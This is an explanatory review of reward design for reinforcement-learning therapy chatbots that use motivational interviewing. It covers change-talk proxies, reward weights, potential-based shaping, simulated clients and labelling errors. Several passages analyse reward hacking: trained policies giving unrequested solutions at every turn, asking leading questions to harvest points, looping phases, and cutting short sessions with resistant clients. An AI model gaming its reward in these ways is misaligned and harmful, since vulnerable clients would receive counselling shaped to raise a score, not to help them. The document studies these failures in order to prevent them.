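The trial is a limited test of MI because the interviewers deliberately stayed neutral about whether the students should use cannabis. About a third of the students had never tried it, though excluding them gave a similar result. The trial's comparison of speech and text is still relevant to therapy chatbots. Text interviews took three times as long and produced half as many words, but change talk made up a similar share of what students said. Students who expressed stronger commitment tended to use less cannabis later if they were interviewed in person, and slightly more if they were interviewed by text. Neither trend was significant on its own, but the difference between them was (p = .007), so a link found in spoken sessions may not hold for typed ones.

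### Clients and counsellors for whom the link may differ

The client and the counsellor may also affect whether change talk matters. Gaume, Magill and colleagues (2013), in *Under what conditions?*, analysed 174 short sessions with heavy-drinking Swiss men aged about 20 who had not sought treatment. Stronger change talk predicted less drinking three months later, even after adjusting for initial drinking. But the full sequence in MI theory, in which good technique strengthens change talk and change talk leads to less drinking, appeared only with more experienced therapists and clients with more severe alcohol problems. Splitting a sample this way can produce chance patterns, so the finding needs repeating. If it holds, a single value of +5 for every client is too high for some of them.

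Evidence from outside Europe and North America is consistent with the meta-analyses. Singla, Hollon and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials for depression*, studied 50 men from a trial in Goa, India, in which lay counsellors with no previous mental health experience treated harmful drinking. Raters judged the quality of counselling in the first session and counted client statements in the second, and interviewers measured drinking three months after the men joined the trial. Men who spoke less against change in the second session later drank less, but the amount of change talk did not predict how much they drank.

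The two counts were also almost unrelated (r = −.08). Clients who spoke more in favour of change did not speak any less against it, so the two kinds of talk were not opposite ends of one scale, although a reward of plus and minus 5 might suggest that they are. The sample was small, and the researchers used a looser significance threshold than usual (p < .10). They also chose equal numbers of men who had and had not recovered, so the size of the link between speech and outcome may not apply to the trial as a whole.

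### What the correlations mean for a reward

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. The proportion of change talk (correlation .16) therefore accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in clients' outcomes, and sustain talk (.19) accounts for about 4 per cent.

Suppose a researcher splits clients into two equal groups by their proportion of change talk. If change talk and outcomes both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .16 between them means that about 55 of every 100 clients in the upper group will do better than the typical client, compared with 45 of every 100 in the lower group. This difference would be worth knowing in a study of thousands of people, but it is a weak basis for judging one conversation.

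Training aims to raise the proxy, so a designer also needs to know how much a large rise would improve the outcome. A rise of two standard deviations in the proportion of change talk would take a client from the middle of the range to about the 98th percentile. With a correlation of .16, that rise would predict an improvement in outcome of 0.32 standard deviations, which would move the client from the middle to about the 63rd percentile. A change of the same size in sustain talk would predict a change in outcome of 0.38 standard deviations. Both figures assume that the talk causes the outcome and that the relationship stays the same at levels counsellors rarely reach.

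The link between client speech and outcomes could be stronger than these measured correlations, because coding mistakes and inaccurate reports of drinking both tend to weaken them. Magill, Apodaca and colleagues still stress that the effects are small and conclude that "more must be happening in the MI therapy room" than the theory describes.

The correlations also don't support equal weights of +5 and −5. The amount of sustain talk predicts outcome but the amount of change talk doesn't, so a statement in favour of change should not cancel out a statement against it. Two invented sessions show how far the reward can depart from the evidence.

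| | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| Change statements | 30 | 6 |
| Sustain statements | 25 | 2 |
| Reward at +5 and −5 | +25 | +20 |
| Proportion of change talk | .55 | .75 |

Session A earns the higher reward because it has five more statements for change than against, while session B has only four more. But the client in session A was almost evenly divided, while the client in session B spoke for change three times as often as against it. Session B also has far less sustain talk. Both measures that predict outcomes therefore favour session B, and its client is somewhat more likely to do better, but the reward trains the system to produce more sessions like A.

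A designer could reward the proportion instead, but a session with one statement in favour of change and none against would then score 100 per cent, higher than session B. A system trained on this measure could learn to end the session as soon as the client spoke in favour of change. Requiring a minimum length or number of statements would prevent the simplest form of this, but the system would still score higher by steering away from subjects the client had doubts about.

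Copying the correlations directly into the reward would be worse. Change talk would earn nothing and sustain talk would lose points, so the best possible score would be zero, and the system could most reliably get it by never mentioning drinking.

### Whether speaking for change causes it

A reward based on what clients say needs that talk to have some effect on outcomes as well as predict them, because the system earns its points by changing what clients say. In the short video *Change Talk and Sustain Talk*, William Miller, one of the founders of MI, explains that the balance of a client's arguments predicts change, then imagines the obvious objection that this is no surprise: "Motivated clients get better, and unmotivated clients don't."

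Client speech can predict drinking even when the counselling has no effect. Suppose one client's wife has told him that she will leave if he keeps drinking. He talks a great deal about stopping, and over the next few months he drinks less. Another man who sees the same counsellor faces no such pressure and says little in favour of change. In a study of clients like these, change talk would be associated with less drinking. A system rewarded for change talk would increase its reward by getting the second man to repeat the first man's sentences, but this would not give him the first man's reason to stop.

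The pooled correlations could reflect differences between clients that existed before counselling. Magill, Apodaca and colleagues collected simple correlations, unadjusted for other differences between clients, so that the studies would be comparable. People who drink heavily before counselling probably defend their drinking more and also drink more afterwards, which would produce a correlation even if the talk had no effect. Adjusting for earlier behaviour only partly solves this problem, and the results have been mixed. After adjustment, the strength of change talk still predicted drinking among the young Swiss men, but commitment did not predict cannabis use among the students.

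MI theorists have grounds to think that speaking in favour of change strengthens a person's commitment to it. Miller and Rose (2009), in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, propose that MI works through two components. The first is the relationship, especially the counsellor's empathy. The second is technical, in that the counsellor draws out and reinforces change talk, which then helps to bring about the change. The idea rests partly on self-perception theory, which holds that people learn what they believe by observing their own behaviour, including what they say. *Motivational Interviewing: moving from why to how with autonomy support* (2012) adds that people often become more committed to a position the more they argue for it. On this view, the drinker who says that he is no use to his son in the morning may take that motive more seriously because he has said it aloud.

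This account requires that counsellors can influence change talk, and there is good evidence that they can. In *Chasing change talk*, Glynn and Moyers (2010) had counsellors alternate within a session between drawing out change talk and analysing the circumstances of the client's drinking. Clients spoke more in favour of change when the counsellor was trying to draw it out. Since each client experienced both approaches, differences in motivation between clients can't explain the result. The experiment shows that what a counsellor does affects the proxy, which is necessary for a system to learn from it. It doesn't show that the extra change talk reduced anyone's drinking.

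The link from counsellor technique to client speech also looks weak. In the 2018 review, counsellors who used a higher proportion of MI-consistent techniques had clients with a higher proportion of change talk, but the correlation was only .11. If this link and the link from client talk to outcome (.16) are both causal, multiplying them gives about .02, so improving technique by one standard deviation would reduce problem behaviour by about a fiftieth of a standard deviation through its effect on client talk. The true figure may be higher, because nearly all the counsellors in these trials were well trained and closely supervised, and the effect of skill is hard to detect when skill varies little.

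The effect of change talk may also depend on how the counsellor obtains it. *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing* (2012) points out that guilt or outside pressure can also lead people to speak in favour of change. Self-determination theory distinguishes motives that people accept as their own from those that feel imposed. A client may say "I need to stop" from either kind of motive, and the usual codes don't separate the two.

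Dobber, Latour and colleagues (2020), in *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence*, found examples of change talk that therapists had elicited too easily. They studied 66 sessions in which therapists new to MI encouraged 14 patients with schizophrenia to keep taking their medication. One therapist asked, "You're sleeping well, aren't you, on these medications?" The patient had only to agree. Dobber and colleagues judged such change talk to be of poor quality and found no sign that it helped patients argue themselves into changing. They could only infer this from transcripts and did not measure whether patients took their medication. If a program counted a yes to such a question as change talk, it would add 5 points, so training would reward a system for asking questions that patients can easily agree with.

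To test whether change talk affects what clients do afterwards, an experiment could randomly assign them to counselling that draws out more or less of it, keeping everything else as similar as possible. None of the studies described here did this.

### What a penalty for sustain talk discourages

Sustain talk predicts worse outcomes more reliably than change talk predicts better ones, but the −5 is still a problem because good MI counselling also produces sustain talk. In the 2018 review, counsellors who used more MI-consistent techniques heard more change talk (r = .55) and also more sustain talk (r = .40). Both correlations are partly due to session length, since longer sessions contain more of all three kinds of speech. In the 2014 review, the correlation between technique and change talk was .52 in studies that compared totals for whole sessions, but only .09 in studies that looked at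 what clients said immediately after the counsellor spoke.

Magill, Apodaca and colleagues do not think length explains the whole link with sustain talk. MI is supposed to make it safe for people to examine both sides of a decision, and someone with mixed feelings will say things against change when a counsellor listens well.

Dobber and colleagues calculated how often each type of therapist statement was immediately followed by change talk or sustain talk. Their data show which counselling techniques a reward of +5 for change talk and −5 for sustain talk would favour. Subtracting the probability of sustain talk from that of change talk and multiplying by 5 gives the average reward each type of therapist statement would have earned on the patient's next statement.

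| What the therapist does | Chance of change talk next | Chance of sustain talk next | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects a reason or intention to take medication | .74 | .02 | +3.60 |
| Asks about taking medication | .69 | .04 | +3.25 |
| Asks about both sides | .36 | .19 | +0.85 |
| Reflects both sides | .29 | .24 | +0.25 |
| Warns, confronts or gives unrequested advice or opinions | .07 | .04 | +0.15 |
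| Affirms, supports, asks permission or stresses the patient's control | .06 | .04 | +0.10 |
| Asks about not taking medication | .08 | .58 | −2.50 |
| Reflects a reason or intention not to take medication | .05 | .67 | −3.10 |

A system that learned from these rewards would repeatedly ask about the benefits of medication. It would rarely ask what the patient disliked about the drugs, though several patients had serious concerns about side effects and independence. It would also have almost no reason to prefer affirming a patient to warning him, because neither usually leads to talk about medication in the next reply. The figures come from 14 patients and cover only that reply, so they don't measure what a technique achieves over a whole session. But the main pattern also appeared in *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* (2026), a study of people in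 treatment for substance use, where clients mostly spoke for or against change depending on which side the therapist's question or reflection addressed.

The table also suggests another reason for caution about the pooled correlation for sustain talk. If clients talk about whichever side the counsellor raises, a low count may mean that a client has few doubts about changing, or that nobody asked about them. Therapists in ordinary counselling usually do ask, so the count provides some information about the client. Once a system has learned not to ask, the count falls for everyone and loses much of that information.

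Magill, Apodaca and colleagues reject the idea that counsellors should avoid sustain talk, although their own review links it to worse outcomes. They argue that avoiding it would bring back the kind of counselling MI was meant to replace. They distinguish ambivalence that a client has only explored from ambivalence that he has also resolved. A client who explains why he drinks, considers how it harms him and then decides to cut down may produce as much sustain talk as one who never decides to change. The penalty is the same for both, even though the first client may have needed to say those things before he could decide.

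However, exploring ambivalence is not always helpful. *Therapist effects on client drinking across four motivational interviewing sessions* (Magill, Stout and Apodaca, 2012) followed adults with alcohol use disorders through a 12-week treatment. Among clients who were not very ready to change, a greater focus on ambivalence was associated with more drinking. Dwelling on the case for drinking may have done harm, or therapists may have spent more time on ambivalence with the clients who were struggling most.

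A penalty on sustain talk could apply only late in the session, after the client has had a chance to talk through his doubts. This would fit the distinction between explored and resolved ambivalence, but early sustain talk may also predict outcomes. In a 2018 study by Rodriguez and colleagues, which Magill, Bernstein and colleagues discuss, people who were using drugs or alcohol at follow-up had voiced more sustain talk early in their sessions than people who were not. Early sustain talk may be a useful sign to a counsellor that a client needs more help.

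## How the size of each reward shapes what is learned

Galland and colleagues deduct 5 points each time a client speaks against change (sustain talk). This has little effect on a session's total because the phase bonuses in the same table are 10 to 40 times as large. Conversations end after 40 turns, so a client would have to defend their drinking in every turn to lose the 200 points that a single plan adds.

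### What the rewards add up to

The shortest session that takes a client through every phase contains two expressed feelings, two pieces of personal information, a realisation and a plan. The 2025 paper doesn't specify whether each of these acts earns a bonus or each phase earns its bonus only once. The total is 650 (50 + 50 + 100 + 100 + 150 + 200) if every act counts, or 500 if each phase counts once. In the team's 2026 article, every act earns a reward up to a limit and planning requires two realisations, so the shortest complete session earns 800.

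Under any of these counts, sustain talk cannot cancel the bonuses. Canceling even 500 points would take 100 statements against change, and a client has time for only 40. The table below uses the 2026 rules and gives each of the client's 40 replies one label.

| What the client says | Phase bonuses | Change and sustain talk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks for change in all 40 replies | 0 | +200 | 200 |
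| Expresses two feelings, shares two pieces of information, then speaks against change 36 times | +300 | −180 | 120 |
| Goes through every phase, makes one plan, and speaks against change in the other 33 replies | +800 | −165 | 635 |

The first client spoke for change in every reply, yet his session scores less than a third as much as that of the third client, who defended his drinking in most of his replies. The first client earns no bonuses because he never mentioned a feeling, and the later bonuses depend on the earlier ones. The evidence on sustain talk would favour the first client.

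The totals also depend on whose act earns the planning bonus, which the 2025 paper leaves open to two readings.

Under the first interpretation, the client earns the bonus. If nothing limits how often it applies, a client who says "I'll cut down" in ten late replies adds at least 2,000 points.

On the second reading, the counsellor's own act earns the reward. "Planning with the patient" would qualify, and perhaps "giving a solution" too, since Galland and colleagues count providing solutions as planning in their analysis of the conversations. A counsellor whose client rejects a plan would gain 200 points for proposing it and lose 5 for the objection, so ten rejected plans would earn 1,950 points. The 2026 rules remove this incentive by rewarding only the client's acts.

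### What the system learned to do

In Galland and colleagues' study, the full version of the system used engaging acts throughout the conversation, focusing acts in the last three-quarters of it, and evoking and planning acts towards the end. This is roughly the order the reward was meant to encourage. However, the sub-policies did not follow the textbook order exactly, because the one that mixed focusing and planning tended to come before the one for evoking, even though the reward includes a planning bonus only after evoking. The researchers assigned the phase labels using their own rules of thumb, which they acknowledge are subjective, so the order is only suggestive.

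A version without the two levels learned to use one act, "Give solution", at every turn. The researchers comment that this "may provide immediate rewards with the simulated users" but doesn't follow MI, which avoids giving clients solutions they haven't asked for. This version averaged 290 points, against 235 for the prompted language model. The gap is small given how much the scores vary, but even a tie would mean that the reward failed to distinguish a counsellor that only gives advice from one that had been told how to practise MI.

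The 200-point bonus may have attracted the system to planning acts, but the average score of 290 is not enough to tell whether it did. A system that only gives solutions never chooses a closing act, so its conversations should have run to the 40-turn limit. If every solution had earned 200 points once planning opened, ten of them would have added 2,000, so an average of 290 would mean that planning seldom opened. Even if the bonus applied only once, a session that earned it would score at least 325. The four phases would give 500 points, and the client would remove at most 175 by speaking against change in all 35 of his remaining replies. At least some sessions must therefore have ended without the bonus. A session could also reach 290 with no planning bonus, from two feelings (100 points) and 38 statements in favour of change, so the same average could come from a simulated client that agreed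 with everything.

A third version kept the two levels but trained the master policy without meta-learning. That policy ended up choosing mostly the same sub-policy regardless of the client, and the average fell to 233, no better than the prompted model.

All three versions trained on the same reward table and ended up behaving in three different ways, so the weights cannot be the whole explanation. Several other causes are plausible:

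- The simulated client may reward bad counselling. It is a language model, and if it accepts advice more readily than people do, giving solutions works better in training than it would in a clinic.
- Galland and colleagues suggest that, without meta-learning, the order in which the client profiles came up can bias the master policy.
- The version without two levels had to learn the whole conversation at once. If it had the same information as a sub-policy, it also had no count of feelings or facts, and so no direct way of knowing which bonus was available.
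- Training was unstable. The researchers used small batches and few conversations per round to save computing time, and a single run can settle on one act by chance.

The comparisons in the 2025 paper vary the system's structure but not the reward weights, so they don't show how much the weights contributed. Measuring that would require training the same system several times with different reward values and the same simulated client.

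### How unequal rewards distort a policy

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call a reward misweighted if it covers the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. They trained systems on nine faulty rewards, four of them misweighted, in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and a video game. When they enlarged the systems' neural networks, results on the true objective got worse for only one of the four, a traffic reward with too small a penalty for changing lanes. That decline was sudden. With a misweighted reward in the video game, larger networks did no harm, but longer training did, after a period in which the proxy and the true reward had risen together.

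Wrong weights can therefore be harmless for a long time. Later research, mostly on language models, has helped to explain when they matter.

One cause is that a reward with large swings drowns out a reward with small ones. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, studied a training method that produces several replies to the same prompt, adds up the rewards for each, and reinforces the replies that score above the group's average. They proved that the training signal follows each reward in proportion to how much that reward varies. If the rewards vary independently, the correlation between one of them and the signal is

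its own standard deviation ÷ the standard deviation of the total

If the points for change and sustain talk have a standard deviation of 30 across therapy sessions and the phase bonuses have one of 160, the total has a standard deviation of about 163. The bonuses then correlate .98 with the total, while the points for change and sustain talk correlate only .18. Galland and colleagues used a different training method, so the proof does not fully apply, but this relation between a sum and its parts holds for any method. A policy trained on these totals would get a strong signal about phases but only a weak one about whether the client was arguing for or against change.

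Ichihara and colleagues saw this effect when they rewarded models for both the accuracy and the readability of their translations into Japanese. The readability score varied more, and one model's readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In the most extreme example, the model wrote an English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. When the researchers rescaled each reward separately before adding them, a language model acting as judge rated the trained model's translations better than the original model's 69 per cent of the time, up from 36 per cent without the rescaling.

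Rescaling each reward separately gives them all roughly equal influence, which is also a choice of weights. In therapy, change talk would count as much as a completed phase, and the outcome studies don't support that either. Researchers are still working on how to combine rewards of different sizes. *CorrGRPO* (2026) keeps the total reward the same and changes only how training rescales it, because large correlated rewards can otherwise suppress the signal from smaller ones.

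Training also tends to favor whichever reward is easiest to earn. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models for solving mathematics problems correctly and for keeping their answers short. Short answers are easier to produce than correct ones, and one model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 training steps while its accuracy dropped. In a larger model, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, and answers clearly became longer only at 0.25.

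This gives some support to the way Galland and colleagues set their bonuses. They made the later bonuses larger because the later steps are harder, and Liu and colleagues found that weights must differ greatly to offset a difference in difficulty. But Liu and colleagues had more success when they rewarded a short answer only if it was also correct than when they adjusted the weights. With their own training method, accuracy on a set of hard competition problems rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Changing the weights also had more predictable effects once this condition was in place.

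Galland and colleagues instead count the hard things only after the client has done the easy ones (expressing feelings and sharing information), so a system that never gets further still keeps its first 300 points. A designer who followed Liu and colleagues would make the easy reward depend on the hard one. For example, a client's statement in favour of change could earn its 5 points only if the counsellor had just asked an open question. Agreement with a leading question such as "You're sleeping better without the beer, aren't you?" would then earn nothing.

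Thresholds create a different problem, because a system gains no reward for exceeding them. Suppose a client says he feels annoyed and tired, then adds that he is frightened of ending up like his father. A good counsellor would stay with the fear, but under the 2026 rules this third feeling adds no points, while a question about his drinking habits may add 100. The count also ignores depth, so "a bit tired" moves the client as far towards the next phase as his fear would have if he had mentioned it earlier.

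A bonus with no limit gives the system a reason to repeat itself. The 2026 rules stop rewarding feelings, information and realisations after two of each, but set no limit on plans. A client who promises to keep weeknights dry, then to keep Mondays dry, then to pour away the beer in the fridge could earn 600 points for what a counsellor would regard as one plan. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm were training a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

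The discount factor, γ, changes the relative size of rewards even when the reward table stays the same. Suppose the client expresses a feeling on turn 1, for 50 points, and makes a plan on turn 30, for 200. With γ = 0.99, the plan is worth 200 × 0.99²⁹, or about 149 points, at the start of the conversation, roughly three times as much as the feeling. With γ = 0.9, it is worth about 9 points, less than a fifth as much as the feeling, so the system would have little incentive to work towards a plan. Galland and colleagues do not list a discount factor among their training settings, so readers cannot tell from the paper how much the 200-point bonus was worth at the start of a conversation.

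This may partly explain why the two-level version did better. Its master policy decides once every three turns, so turn 30 falls within its tenth decision. If training applies the 0.9 discount once per decision, the plan is worth about 77 points to the master policy at the start instead of 9. Its advantage could then come partly from discounting later rewards less, and not from having learned the phases of MI.

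The system can also influence how long a conversation lasts by choosing when to say goodbye. For example, if a resistant client's replies favour change three times in ten and oppose it seven times in ten, the system loses an average of 2 points per reply. With 30 turns left, closing avoids an expected loss of 60 points, so the system would continue only if it had a better than 60 per cent chance of earning a 100-point bonus. With a cooperative client who has reached planning, every further turn might bring another 200 points, so the system has a reason to continue until the limit. It would therefore give short sessions to the clients who most need time and prolong sessions with those who are ready to leave.

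### Bonuses that guide without changing the goal

Reinforcement learning has a standard answer to some of these problems. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add a guiding bonus without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state a number, its potential Φ, which can represent progress. Moving from a state s to the next state s′ then earns an extra reward of

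F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The system gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this bonus, F, leaves the best policies unchanged. They also proved that a designer who knows nothing more about the task can't be sure of this with a bonus of any other form.

Under the 2026 rules, a client earns 100 points for reaching focusing, another 200 for evoking and another 300 for planning. These phase bonuses can be recast in this way by setting the potentials to 0 for engaging, 100 for focusing, 300 for evoking and 600 for planning. In the example below, γ is 1 and the client has second thoughts during planning, so the counsellor goes back to evoking before trying planning again. The middle column shows a simpler design that rewards every step forward and ignores steps back.

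| Move | Bonus for every step forward | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging to focusing | +100 | +100 |
| Focusing to evoking | +200 | +200 |
| Evoking to planning | +300 | +300 |
| Planning back to evoking | 0 | −300 |
| Evoking to planning again | +300 | +300 |
| End of conversation | 0 | −600 |
| Total | +900 | 0 |

The simpler bonus gives the system 300 points each time it moves a client from planning back to evoking and then to planning again, so the system benefits from unsettling a client who has made up his mind. The potential-based bonus gives no net points for this round trip. The system can still go back to evoking when the client needs it, because it regains the lost points as soon as he is ready to plan.

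With γ below 1, the points from a loop no longer sum to exactly zero. At γ = 0.9, going back from planning loses 330 points (0.9 × 300 − 600) and returning earns 240 (0.9 × 600 − 300). Discounting the second move by one turn gives −330 + 216, or −114. Staying in planning for the same two turns loses 60 points per turn (0.9 × 600 − 600), which also totals −114 after discounting. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single moves around a loop can still earn points, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

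The reason is that the potentials cancel. Each move adds the potential of the state it reaches, and the next move takes it away again, so only the first and last potentials are left. For a conversation of T turns, *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the new return G′ in terms of the old return G:

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the system does, so it cannot favour one policy over another. Different policies end their conversations in different states, however, so the final potential Φ(s_T) can favour one of them unless the designer sets it to zero whenever a conversation ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each bonus disappears from the total because the next move subtracts it, but no move follows the last state to subtract the final bonus.

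In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives an example in which one action leads to a goal worth 100 points and another to a goal worth nothing. If the worthless goal has a potential of 1,000 and the good one a potential of 10, the system learns to prefer the worthless goal.

Galland and colleagues' bonuses for feelings, information and realisations come close to meeting the theorem's conditions. Each bonus stops after two acts, so the system cannot keep collecting it by repeating them, and with γ = 1 each bonus equals the rise in a potential that measures the client's progress. But the scheme leaves out the last row of the table, so a session that reaches planning keeps its 600 points when it ends. The bonuses therefore become part of the goal, and they reward the system for hurrying when it has to choose between a hurried session and a careful one.

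To correct this, the designer would subtract the accumulated potential at the end of every conversation, including those that reach the 40-turn limit and those the client abandons. This only takes back points the system received as guidance, so it doesn't penalize ending. If γ is 1, Klassen also requires that every conversation eventually end whatever the policy does, which a turn limit ensures. The potential must also depend only on what the state records, such as the current phase, and the designer must fix it before training. Bahrpeyma describes versions that change during training, but they need extra rules about which potential applies to each move.

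The correction, setting the final potential to zero, has a drawback when the only underlying reward is for reaching a goal. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that every attempt that misses the goal then has the same return, however close it came. The paper's method leaves the final potentials in place, which speeds up learning but may change which policy is best. In therapy, a designer might reasonably object that a client who felt heard but made no plan still benefited from the session. If so, feeling heard is part of what the therapy is for, and the underlying reward should include it directly instead of relying on the shaping term to reward it.

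Potentials also need to be a sensible size. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, described by Klassen, a program on a grid had to collect four numbered flags in order before reaching a goal, much as an MI system has to get through its phases. They based the potential on a rough estimate of the number of steps left. The ideal potential of a state is the reward that the best policy could still earn from there. If the underlying reward is 5 points for change talk and −5 for sustain talk, no state in a 40-turn conversation can be worth more than 200, so a potential of 600 for planning is far too high, even though the theorem would still hold.

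Shaping amounts to giving the system a first guess about how good each state is, so an unsuitable potential can slow learning. Bahrpeyma cites a 2003 result by Wiewiora that a learner storing its estimates in a table learns the same way whether it receives potential-based bonuses or receives none and starts with the potentials as its estimates. This equivalence is not guaranteed for neural networks. Bahrpeyma also discusses experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding the same constant to every potential improved learning, though in theory it should make no difference.

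The theorem also covers only the best possible policy, so it does not guarantee what a system will have learned after 41 rounds of training with an unpredictable simulated client. Galland and colleagues could have used perfectly designed potentials and still found a version that only gave solutions.

### Faults that shaping preserves

Shaping doesn't change the best policy, so it doesn't correct any fault in the underlying reward. If the phase bonuses were turned into potential differences, the underlying reward would be +5 for change talk and −5 for sustain talk. The two invented sessions compared earlier would still score 25 and 20 points, so the system would still prefer the client who was almost evenly divided to the one who mostly spoke for change. Given enough training, it would also learn to ask questions that clients can easily agree with, and the phases would only help it learn this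 sooner.

A designer therefore has to decide whether the phases are guidance or goals. If they are guidance, they belong in the potential, and the design then depends on how well change and sustain talk represent the outcome. If making a plan is valuable in itself, its reward should stay in the total, but that value needs separate evidence. The studies that counted clients' commitments found that the number did not predict better outcomes, so the evidence for the largest reward in the table is weak.

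Better weights would not be enough either. Pan and colleagues distinguished misweighting from two other kinds of fault. An ontological fault substitutes a different measure for the intended one, such as average speed for journey time. A scope fault applies the intended measure in too few places, such as monitoring traffic on the motorway but not on the side streets. Five of their nine rewards led to worse results as the systems became more capable, and four of those five had ontological or scope faults. The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the simulations, so checking the correlation would not have revealed the problem.

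Both kinds of fault have close parallels in therapy. Counting two expressed feelings as engagement uses the wrong measure if the client names them without trusting the counsellor. Scoring only what he says during the session leaves out whether he drinks less in the following months. Changing the size of the rewards, from 50 points to 30 or from 200 to 80, would not correct either fault.

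## Simulated clients and automatic labels

Every point in Galland and colleagues' reward table depends on what a client says and how a program labels it. During training, the client is also simulated. The dialogue manager picks an act, such as reflecting, and a language model words it. Another language model, instructed to play a drinker who resists change, answers, "I suppose I could skip Mondays." A program then labels that answer. If the label is "changing unhealthy behaviour", the system gains 5 points and becomes slightly more likely to reflect in similar situations.

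The reward can therefore be wrong even if the designers chose sensible values, because a real drinker might never have given the simulated client's answer, or the label might not fit that answer.

### Why developers use simulated clients

Galland and colleagues' system learned over thousands of conversations, and real people in the early ones would have received poor counselling. With simulated clients, a policy can learn bad behaviour, such as badgering a drinker, without hurting anyone. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, point out that studies with real clients are slow and expensive, and that exposing people to an unqualified program raises ethical concerns.

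Simulation also lets a developer stop a conversation at one remark, try three different replies and see where each leads. This is impossible with a real client, who would remember the first reply when answering the second.

### Clients that agree too easily

Developers usually make a simulated client by giving a general-purpose language model a profile of a person and asking it to play the part. Companies train these models to be agreeable, and the models stay agreeable when playing a client. Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling*, found that some simulated clients agreed to change for reasons unrelated to the motives in their profiles, or accepted plans other than the ones they were supposed to prefer. Others contradicted their stated beliefs or were more open to advice than their profiles allowed.

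A simulated client that agrees too readily raises every system's score, but it does more harm by shrinking the differences between scores. Training reinforces a counsellor's response when it scores higher than the alternatives. If the client agrees whatever the counsellor does, good and bad counselling score nearly the same.

Zhu and colleagues measured this with three automated counsellors for smokers. They instructed the first to be persuasive and confrontational, which is discouraged in MI, and the second to follow MI. The third received the same instructions as the second, plus a suitable strategy for each turn. All three talked with simulated clients based on 83 profiles the team had extracted from real smokers' conversations with a chatbot. The table shows how often the client committed to change after discussing possible next steps.

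| Counsellor | Ordinary simulated client | Staged simulated client |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | 89% | 0% |
| MI instructions | 94% | 23% |
| MI instructions and a strategy for each turn | 100% | 99% |

With the ordinary client, the confrontational counsellor did almost as well as the one that followed motivational interviewing (MI). A language model that graded the sessions gave the confrontational counsellor 3.94 out of 5 for cultivating change talk, but only 1.01 for partnership. Rewarding a system for commitments from this client would do little to discourage confrontation.

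The staged client, Evoke-Sim, starts with its reasons for and against smoking hidden and reveals at most one per turn, only when the counsellor asks about it. The counsellor has to bring out both sides of the client's ambivalence first, then build up change talk, then turn to next steps. If the counsellor confronts the client, it refuses to answer or defends its smoking. If the counsellor keeps pressing for a commitment too early, it ends the conversation.

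These rules separate the counsellors well, but they fix in advance what a designer might hope to test. Confrontation fails with this client because its programmers decided that it should, so the 0 per cent is not evidence about real smokers. The 99 per cent also overstates the best counsellor's skill, because that counsellor chose its strategies using the same internal signals that control the client. Neither a human counsellor nor a system talking to a person would have access to such signals.

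When Evoke-Sim talked with the counsellor that had only MI instructions, 47 per cent of its turns still introduced facts that were not in the visible part of its profile, compared with 55 per cent for the ordinary client. The figure for real smokers was 7 per cent, although this comparison favours them because the profiles came from their own conversations. A reward for personal information scores an invented sister or new job as highly as a real one.

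### How label errors change the return

A realistic answer still earns the wrong reward if the program mislabels it. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 label what clients were doing in 86 real MI sessions, and two people then reviewed the labels and agreed on the correct ones. GPT-4 correctly labelled about 85 per cent of the clients' actions, such as denying a problem, hesitating or planning, and about 87 per cent of their stages of readiness to change. These figures are only a rough guide to how well a program would label client speech for a reward, because the categories differ from change talk and sustain talk, and reviewers who start from a program's labels may be inclined to accept them.

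A program with 85 per cent accuracy mislabels 6 of the 40 client replies in a full-length session. Suppose a client speaks for change in 8 replies and against it in 12, and the other 20 are neutral. The table shows two programs that each make 6 mistakes.

| Labels | Change | Sustain | Neutral | Return at +5 and −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 12 | 20 | −20 |
| Six errors that balance out | 10 | 14 | 16 | −20 |
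| Six errors in favour of change | 14 | 9 | 17 | +25 |

The last program mislabels three sustain statements and three neutral ones as change talk. Each mislabelled sustain statement raises the total by 10 points, because the system gains 5 instead of losing 5. Both programs are 85 per cent accurate, but one of them scores a session that leaned against change as leaning towards it. A published accuracy figure is therefore of limited use to a reward designer without a breakdown of which labels the program confuses.

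Random labelling mistakes slow learning down but tend to average out over thousands of conversations. Mistakes that depend on what the counsellor does are more harmful, because the policy can learn to cause them. Suppose a polite "Sure, maybe" should be labelled neutral, but a program labels it as change talk three times in ten. A leading question that always gets this answer earns an average of 1.5 points. An open question that draws change talk half the time and sustain talk three times in ten, with every label correct, earns an average of only 1 point. Training would favour the leading question, even though it never produced real change talk.

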